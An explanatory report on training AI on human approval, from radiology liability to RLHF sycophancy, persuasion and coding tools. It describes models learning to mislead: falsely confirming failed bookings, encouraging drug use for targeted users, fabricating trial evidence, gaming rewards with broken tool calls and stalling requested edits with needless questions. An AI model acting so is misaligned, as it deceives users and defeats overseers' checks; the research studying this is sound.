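The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had been right. When the AI made the mistake too, they did not blame the radiologist significantly less than when there was no AI. Information about the AI's error rate reduced the blame, especially in the case of the brain bleed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, said that people may think of AI as magic that "gets everything perfect".

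These results concern only radiologists who missed a real abnormality. No participant read about a radiologist who dismissed a false alarm, because nobody sues over that, or about one who acted on a false alarm and put a healthy patient through a biopsy. Radiologists don't know which flags are false, so the safest course legally may be to act on all of them. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will order more follow-up scans and examinations for this reason.

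Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half of the flags are false alarms. A good radiologist dismisses all 50 false alarms but also 2 of the real abnormalities, so she agrees with the AI 48% of the time and is right about 98 of the scans. After reading about the study, she orders further tests for every flagged patient, and her agreement rate rises to 100%. Two more patients get a diagnosis they needed, but 50 get unnecessary tests. The agreement rate doesn't show whether that is an improvement, which depends on the diseases and the tests.

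Following an AI's advice doesn't always protect doctors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults, and German physicians, to judge a doctor who had treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

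When the AI recommended the standard dose, the 1,202 American participants gave an average rating of 5.45 to the doctor who accepted its advice and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, not a meaningful difference. The new study confirmed the results of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had used the same scenario with 2,000 American adults.

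In the same ratings, Americans rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI had supported the chosen dose, whether that dose was unusual or standard. The doctor who gave the unusual dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the scores were 5.45 and 5.03. The differences went in the same direction in both German groups, but some were not statistically significant.

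Both lines of research asked individuals to react to short written cases, whereas real jurors hear from experts on each side and must agree on a verdict. According to Bettelheim, there are few legal precedents, so nobody yet knows how large the risk is. Doctors may still change their behaviour because they fear it. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

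There may be a way to reduce the pressure without encouraging doctors to follow bad advice. In a follow-up study with the brain-bleed case, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When the radiologist read it twice, 53% did. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for care rather than agreement with the AI. But a second reading takes time, and saving time is one reason hospitals buy such systems.

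### Why overriding helped in some workplaces

Overrides were most harmful where the algorithm had a clear advantage over the staff. The hiring test predicted how well people would do in a single, uniform job, and its makers had built it from the records of earlier workers. The managers who overrode it mostly didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

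Staff did better when they had information that the algorithm lacked. The child-welfare screeners could see the accurate records behind a faulty score. At the car-parts retailer, the same merchants, using the same tool, made money by overriding it on growing products and lost money by overriding it on mature ones, so differences in judgment between workplaces are unlikely to explain the results alone. An employer deciding whether to allow overrides should therefore ask what information staff have that the algorithm lacks, and should expect the answer to vary by type of decision.

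Staff's extra information helps only if they act on it. Zara's managers may well have had information about their own countries that the system lacked, but their overrides followed how quickly the stock was selling, which the system had already taken into account. Staff who override mainly in response to data the algorithm already uses are probably adding less than they think. An evaluator can check for this without knowing the right answer in each case, by testing whether the algorithm's own data predict the overrides.

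The employer must also measure the result it wants. The car-parts retailer measured profit, which the tool was meant to increase. The firms in the hiring study measured how long people stayed, which matters a great deal when training takes up much of a short job. The researchers also checked output per hour in case managers were pursuing that instead. In child welfare, as explained earlier, the recorded outcome can be a poor proxy for what staff care about. An employer that can't measure the result may measure compliance because nothing else is available, and it then has no way to discover that the algorithm is wrong.

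### The results nobody sees

Even an employer with a good measure usually sees the result of only the option that was chosen. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. This selective-outcome problem can make an override look better or worse than it was.

Suppose a manager rejects a green applicant and hires a yellow one, who leaves after 90 days. Green hires at the same firm stay for 110 days on average, so the firm seems to have lost 20 days by the override. But the manager may have rejected the green applicant because the applicant said in the interview that he was moving abroad in a month. If he would have left after 30 days, the firm gained 60 days by the override. The average tenure of green hires is a poor guide to how long a green applicant would have stayed when the manager had a particular reason to reject him.

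Results can also be missing mostly for one kind of override. Suppose child-welfare screeners override the tool on 200 calls. On 100 of them, they investigate despite a low score, and social workers find that 40 families need help. The county can count 40 good overrides and 60 unnecessary visits. On the other 100, the screeners decide not to investigate despite a high score. The county learns nothing more about those children unless somebody calls again. If later reports show serious problems in 15 of these cases, at least 15 of the overrides were wrong, but the true number could be much higher.

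In the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, families whose displayed score was too low were more likely to need services after an investigation, which supports the screeners' decision to visit them. The study has no equivalent check on calls that screeners did not investigate. The comparison with the recalculated score partly fills this gap, but only as far as the tool can be trusted when it works properly.

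Compliance also makes alerts harder to evaluate, because when a doctor cancels a prescription in response to one, nobody learns whether the drug would have harmed the patient. If a hospital persuaded its doctors to follow every alert, it would have no new cases in which a doctor prescribed the drug anyway and the patient was fine, and those cases could show which alerts to switch off.

The most reliable solution is to randomize some of the decisions. A retailer could carry out a random half of its merchants' overrides, use the algorithm's decision for the rest, and compare the profits. Because the merchants would have objected to the algorithm in both halves, the difference would show how much their overrides add to or subtract from profit. A mistake about spark plugs costs little, and the retailer can correct it in the next delivery.

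A county can't do the same with reports of child abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to show screeners wrong scores as an experiment. Leaving a random selection of high-risk children without a visit would be worse. Evaluators can look for cases where the missing result becomes known by chance, as Hoffman and colleagues did with applicants who got the job on a later attempt. Those applicants had waited for the job or applied again, so they may differ from the ones who never came back. The county could also have a second, experienced screener review a sample of the calls that its staff had decided not to investigate, with the score hidden. It could then visit any family that the second screener was worried about.

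## Experiments that train models to win approval

In those workplaces, the algorithm stayed the same no matter how often staff overrode it. Developers can also train a model on people's reactions, using acceptance as the reward, which is the score the model is trained to increase. Training then favours any change that gets people to accept more answers, whether or not it makes the answers better.

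If p is the AI's accuracy, the acceptance rate has two parts:

acceptance rate = p × acceptance of right answers + (1 − p) × acceptance of wrong answers

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. People accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so the acceptance rate is 81%. When they reject an answer, they choose the opposite one, so their final accuracy is 75%. The table shows two changes that training could make.

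| | Acceptance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 81% | 75% |
| The AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% | 84% | 80% |
| People accept 70% of wrong answers instead of 60% | 84% | 72% |

Both changes earn the same reward, but one improves people's decisions and the other makes them worse.

The reward for greater accuracy depends on how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones, a gap of 30 points here. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap is zero and greater accuracy brings no reward. The reward for making wrong answers more convincing depends on how many of them there are. If this AI were right 95% of the time, persuading people to accept 70% of its wrong answers instead of 60% would raise the acceptance rate by only half a point. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest on hard questions, where the AI is often wrong and people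 can't easily check.

More persuasive answers can also improve decisions. If people accepted 95% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, final accuracy would rise from 75% to 77%. But people already accept most of the right answers, so there is soon little left to gain from them. If training continued until people accepted every answer, the acceptance rate would be 100%, but final accuracy would be the AI's own 70%, five points lower than at the start.

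### How training can strengthen a bias

Developers rarely have enough people to judge every answer a model produces during training, so they usually collect judgments on a sample and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

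Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each possible answer changes as follows:

new probability = original probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If the reward for agreeing is one point higher, training with β = 1 raises agreement to about 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If the reward for correcting is higher, the same training makes agreement rarer. A model that agreed in only 1% of its answers would still agree in fewer than 3% at β = 1, so training has little effect where the model is already consistent.

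A reward that favours corrections on average may still train a model to agree with users more often. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of the answers that agree with the user get 0 and the other 10% get 5 because they are unusually charming. Corrections then have the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), and weak training (β = 0.2) makes the model slightly less likely to agree. But with stronger training (β = 1), the few charming answers dominate, and the share of answers that agree rises from 20% before training to 59%. A developer who checked the model early in training might conclude that the problem was going away.

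Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to people who prefer answers that agree with the user, as participants did when they rated flattering advice more highly. In their own experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

### An early test with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would make a model's mistakes more convincing to real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

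For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

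The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
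|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases with little or no gain in correctness. Under the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the same reward.

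Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before. But the later program passed every test the evaluator tried, while the earlier one tended to fail immediately.

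The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' approval of their wrong answers rose much less. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

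### What the reward model could not check

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward model scored the answer and the argument without access to the passage, so it could not tell whether the answer was right. The model in training was given only the start of each passage, which the critics estimate was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

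In terms of the acceptance formula, the reward model accepted right and wrong answers about equally often, so being correct added almost nothing to the reward. Even if correctness had added more, the model being trained couldn't have become much more accurate. Almost the only way it could increase the reward was to argue more convincingly.

The critics then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Shortening the passages therefore made a large difference, but it doesn't fully explain the original result.

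The original researchers told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators have limited information too. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention it. Because of this design, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and is weak evidence about training in which it can.

The re-analysis is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The corrected model was wrong much less often, but its remaining mistakes could still have become more convincing. They also found that the code cut short about 30% of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. These faults are milder, so the programming result is the stronger of the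 two.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

The critics accepted that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. One of them, Micah Carroll, had co-led a study of this problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The study used feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. Language models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

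In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking software returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would find out at the airport that they had no flight, long after giving the chatbot a good rating.

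In another setting, users described a harmful habit or desire, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users rewarded encouragement and others rewarded sound advice, and their descriptions gave clues about which they would reward. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest.

Such selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 2% of its users, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of finding none of it. The average approval rating would also be high, because both kinds of user got answers they liked.

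Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall by much, though the models did better on safety tests.
- They used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

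Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained chatbots and the original. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives a reason to test for more than sycophancy. It argues that exploiting a reward makes models indifferent to truth, which also leads to empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

The study used simulated users designed to give exploitable feedback, so it can't show how many real users would reward a false booking confirmation or bad advice about drugs. It does show that a model can learn to find such users during training, even if they are rare. Paid evaluators may be safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about them and can't adapt its answers to each one.

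### Persuading real people about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied real people on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and told each model which view to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used AI to check 466,769 factual claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

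To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In a second method, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effect of both methods on Llama models, and compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently after the initial stage.

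| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered accuracy slightly. The much larger drop between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's training methods aren't public and may have differed in many ways.

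Models were also 27% more persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Under the instruction to focus on facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The study found some evidence that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, persuasion increased with the number of claims, and after the researchers controlled for that number, inaccurate claims gave no detectable advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making more claims.

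False claims can do harm even when they are a by-product. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims and 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, it made 22.1 claims and 29.7% were inaccurate, or six to seven per conversation.

Political opinions have no ground truth, so this study can't show whether people's decisions got worse. A person could hear several false claims and still end up with a sensible view on housing policy. But the result suggests that training a decision aid to get its recommendations accepted could produce long explanations full of factual claims, some of them false, even if nobody specifically rewards false statements.

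### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when a model's reward is almost entirely the change in a listener's belief. The researchers adapted 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model acted as prosecutor, received a numbered list of the evidence, and tried over three rounds to convince a juror that the defendant was guilty. The juror, a larger model, stated the probability of guilt after each round. Because the list was fixed, the researchers could identify fabricated claims by comparing the prosecutor's arguments with it.

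The two prosecutors were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their training reward was the rise in the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a sceptical juror who began at 10%, the smaller model raised the estimate by 49 points before training and 86 points after. The larger model raised it by 37 points before training and 86 after.

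Fabricated claims rose more than fourfold, from about one per trial to more than six with the sceptical juror. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't on the list and "a public-house surveillance video", an anachronism because the trial took place before the First World War. The models also fabricated more when the researchers had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, although they had not been trained for either task.

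The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that any evidence presented was always true, which probably made fabrication unusually effective. A human juror might not have believed the video. The prosecutor also had to argue for conviction in every case, so it couldn't increase its reward by changing its conclusion about who was guilty. The political chatbots had the same restriction. An ordinary decision aid can change its recommendation, so training can reward accuracy as well as persuasion.

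Wei and colleagues then tried to stop the models from fabricating while keeping them persuasive. They gave the models definitions of 31 acceptable strategies and 11 forbidden ones, such as inventing evidence or dictating the verdict. They also had some models imitate honest arguments before training them to persuade. Both measures reduced the use of forbidden strategies at first, but much of the benefit disappeared as training continued. In some cases, models correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

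A direct penalty worked better. An auditing model checked each trial for forbidden strategies, and each one it found reduced the prosecutor's reward by as much as a 30-point fall in the juror's belief. The best results came from combining the penalty with the list of strategies and honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The number of forbidden strategies fell by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger one. Persuasion still improved by 31.0% and 48.5%, but much less than without a penalty.

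The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion, the category that includes fabricated evidence. It also depended on an auditor with the full list of evidence, which few users of a decision aid would have. People agreed with 95% of a sample of the auditor's judgments, including some on penalised models.

Another approach was to train the prosecutors to recognise fabricated claims. They became almost perfect at it, but used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will stop making false claims once it can identify them.

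Honest methods also worked. Across 8,800 trials, logical appeals and several other acceptable strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest arguments, so the model could learn whichever effective methods were easiest to find.

### When persuasive models lead people to the truth

In some settings, more persuasive models can make people's judgments more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models had access to science-fiction stories that the judges could not read, and judges chose between two answers to a question about each story. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for different answers. In a "consultancy", one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

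| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. The rating model was not given the correct answer. When models acted as judges, their decisions became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive.

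The acceptance formula helps to explain the difference. A lone adviser in this experiment is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy is:

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

Greater persuasiveness helps only if it widens the gap between how well models defend right answers and how well they defend wrong ones. With one adviser, it narrowed the gap because the models improved faster at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room for improvement on incorrect ones.

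In a debate, persuasiveness increased the advantage of the model with the right answer. That model could point out what its opponent had left out, and the story contained better evidence for its side. The software also marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

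The evidence is limited because only models judged the comparison between more and less persuasive debaters, although people also did better with debate than with one adviser. The researchers also selected persuasive arguments instead of training the models to produce them, and training might produce tricks that selection doesn't. The judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't see the text, so the results may not apply when a model also reasons much better than the person judging it.

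Persuasion is more likely to favour the truth when the person or model giving approval can check the evidence, or when somebody else has a reason to expose false claims. These conditions explain much of the difference between the experiments' results. The courtroom juror had no opposing lawyer and had to believe whatever evidence the prosecutor presented. The reward model that scored answers about passages had no access to the passages themselves. When it was given access, training made the answers more accurate.

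Most decision aids, like the lone adviser, present one recommendation and the reasons for it. A hospital could add a second model to argue for the next most likely diagnosis, or mark which of the stated facts appear in the patient's file. Marking the facts would have exposed the invented muscle test in the trial with planted errors, but it wouldn't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from real tests.

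## Coding tools and chatbots tuned on user acceptance

Companies that sell AI assistants can train models on approval at a much larger scale than a laboratory can, because their products record what millions of users accept, keep and praise. Coding assistants provide the simplest record. As a programmer types, the tool shows a suggested continuation in grey, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. The acceptance rate is the share of these suggestions that users accept.

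### Copilot's short suggestions

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions.

Tuning a coding tool on acceptance can favor short suggestions, because a single word is more likely to be right than seven lines of code. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *When to Show a Suggestion?* with a model trained to predict which suggestions Copilot users would accept. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model rank the fragments. When the first line or more of the solution was already on the screen, the top-ranked fragment came from the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and was a single token (a word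 or part of a word) for at least 40. The model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short, so acceptance may not explain the whole bias.

GitHub responded by also measuring accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. Suppose one tool offers ten suggestions of 8 characters each, and a programmer accepts and keeps seven. Another offers ten suggestions of 80 characters each, and the programmer accepts four but later deletes one. The first tool has the higher acceptance rate (70% against 40%), but the second leaves more text in the code (240 characters against 56). GitHub reported that a newer model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

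A programmer can keep a faulty line for years, so GitHub also tests whether the code works. It inserts the model's suggestions into projects that already have thorough tests, then measures how often the program builds and passes those tests. Unlike acceptance, this measures correctness directly, at least for the behaviour the tests cover. A separate language model scores the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub's own developers also try the coding model before the company compares versions on live users.

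Even with these checks, an early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer ignores, so adding one lengthens a suggestion with almost no risk of breaking the program. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

### Cursor's reward for code completion

Cursor, a rival code editor, trains its completion model, Tab, directly on users' decisions to accept or reject. To explain the method, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

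0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance, so at 10% the model scores higher by showing nothing. This reward scheme is a sensible way to reduce interruptions, since even a perfect model can't always predict what a programmer is about to do.

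A suggestion's correctness affects the reward only if it changes whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. If programmers accept an unfamiliar but correct suggestion 40% of the time and a familiar-looking one with a hidden bug 60% of the time, the buggy one gets more than twice the average reward (0.35 against 0.15). The simplified reward also favours splitting suggestions up. A suggestion that the programmer is certain to accept gets 0.75 if shown whole and a total of 1.50 if shown as two halves. Cursor's actual reward takes account of a suggestion's size, which may remove that incentive.

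The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if developers used both models equally, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

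Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was better. Jackson and colleagues reported no measure of bugs, how long the code lasted or how quickly developers finished their work.

A coding tool can raise its acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that users are likely to reject, without improving any suggestion. In the Copilot data that Mozannar and colleagues studied, users accepted 22.5% of suggestions. A filter could have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, and users would have rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users would then have seen 471 and accepted 179, a rate of 38%, but they would have lost 46 suggestions they would have accepted. (The paper gives the new rate as 45.6% because its formula subtracts too few of those lost suggestions.) The researchers warned that acceptance stops being a good measure once it becomes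 a target, and that only a user study could show whether the filter made programmers more productive.

### Training an agent on users' responses

Cursor has since applied similar training to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, retrains the model and tests it, and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

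Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved the tool calls it makes to do things such as read a file. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call effectively scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

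The second fault was harder to recognise. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many. Composer began making far fewer edits, until Cursor changed the reward.

Both behaviours resemble the way Tab shows nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to succeed. That is welcome in Tab, which interrupts users without being asked, but a Composer user has asked for the work.

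### Mistakes that users notice late or never

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they complain when it fails, and each complaint helps the company fix the reward.

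A user's next message is good evidence of failures that stop people working. If a program crashes as soon as the user runs it, the user will probably paste the error message into the chat. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor uses a language model to detect such replies. They treat a user who moves on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, but a user who hasn't noticed a mistake will also move on. Even when Composer was asking too many clarifying questions, Cursor found out by monitoring how often it made edits, not from user complaints.

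Feedback can also come too early to reflect a bug. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that lasted over three weeks. Copilot had replaced a number in an Intel project with a named constant without defining it, which caused an error when the program reached that line. In another project, Copilot wrote a command in a way that could let an attacker run commands of their own. A flaw like that may never cause trouble in ordinary use, so a satisfied user has no reason to report it.

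Liu and colleagues used automated checkers to examine about 302,600 code changes that AI assistants had written in 6,299 public projects. Depending on the assistant, 7.5–14.8% of changes introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. Most were minor, since 89.3% of all the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. But the flawed code that survived would count as a success under Cursor's "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals.

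*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of 1,000 leading GitHub projects, found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files when human review was shallow. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched for developers' descriptions of later repairs, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and found 914 candidates to inspect by hand. This method finds mistakes in accepted code, but only if someone later noticed them and attributed them to the AI in writing.

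Some problems may not be traceable to any single suggestion. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. The researchers estimated that these problems slowed later work. Most of the adopters started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so current tools may do better. But with any tool, a reward based on the next hour's replies would miss this kind of problem.

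Cursor's argument therefore holds best for mistakes that users encounter quickly and can recognise. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes how the company combines tests of correctness with measures from live use. The live measures catch output that a grader scores well but that works badly for developers, and the tests can catch incorrect code that developers like.

### From acceptance to perceived productivity

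The best evidence for using acceptance rates with coding tools comes from GitHub. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to records of how they had used it. The survey asked how far people agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity. Acceptance rate predicted that score better than any other measure they tried:

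| Measure of use | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of displayed suggestions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Share of displayed suggestions accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

Of the measures compared, acceptance had the strongest correlation with how productive people felt. The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounts for about 6% of the variation.

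Whether accepted code stayed unchanged barely predicted how productive programmers felt, which complicates GitHub's later decision to count retained characters. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that rough code can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites most of it. Counting retained characters may therefore undervalue suggestions that help people think. It also overvalues faulty code that nobody notices.

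The researchers pointed out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably not be more productive. They also warned that a company could raise the acceptance rate by cutting suggestions in half, without benefiting users. They recommended acceptance rate for uses such as comparing small changes to the same model, but not as the only criterion of quality. They also noted that perceived productivity can differ from actual productivity.

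### From perceived to measured productivity

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested that difference. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with early-2025 Claude models.

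The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

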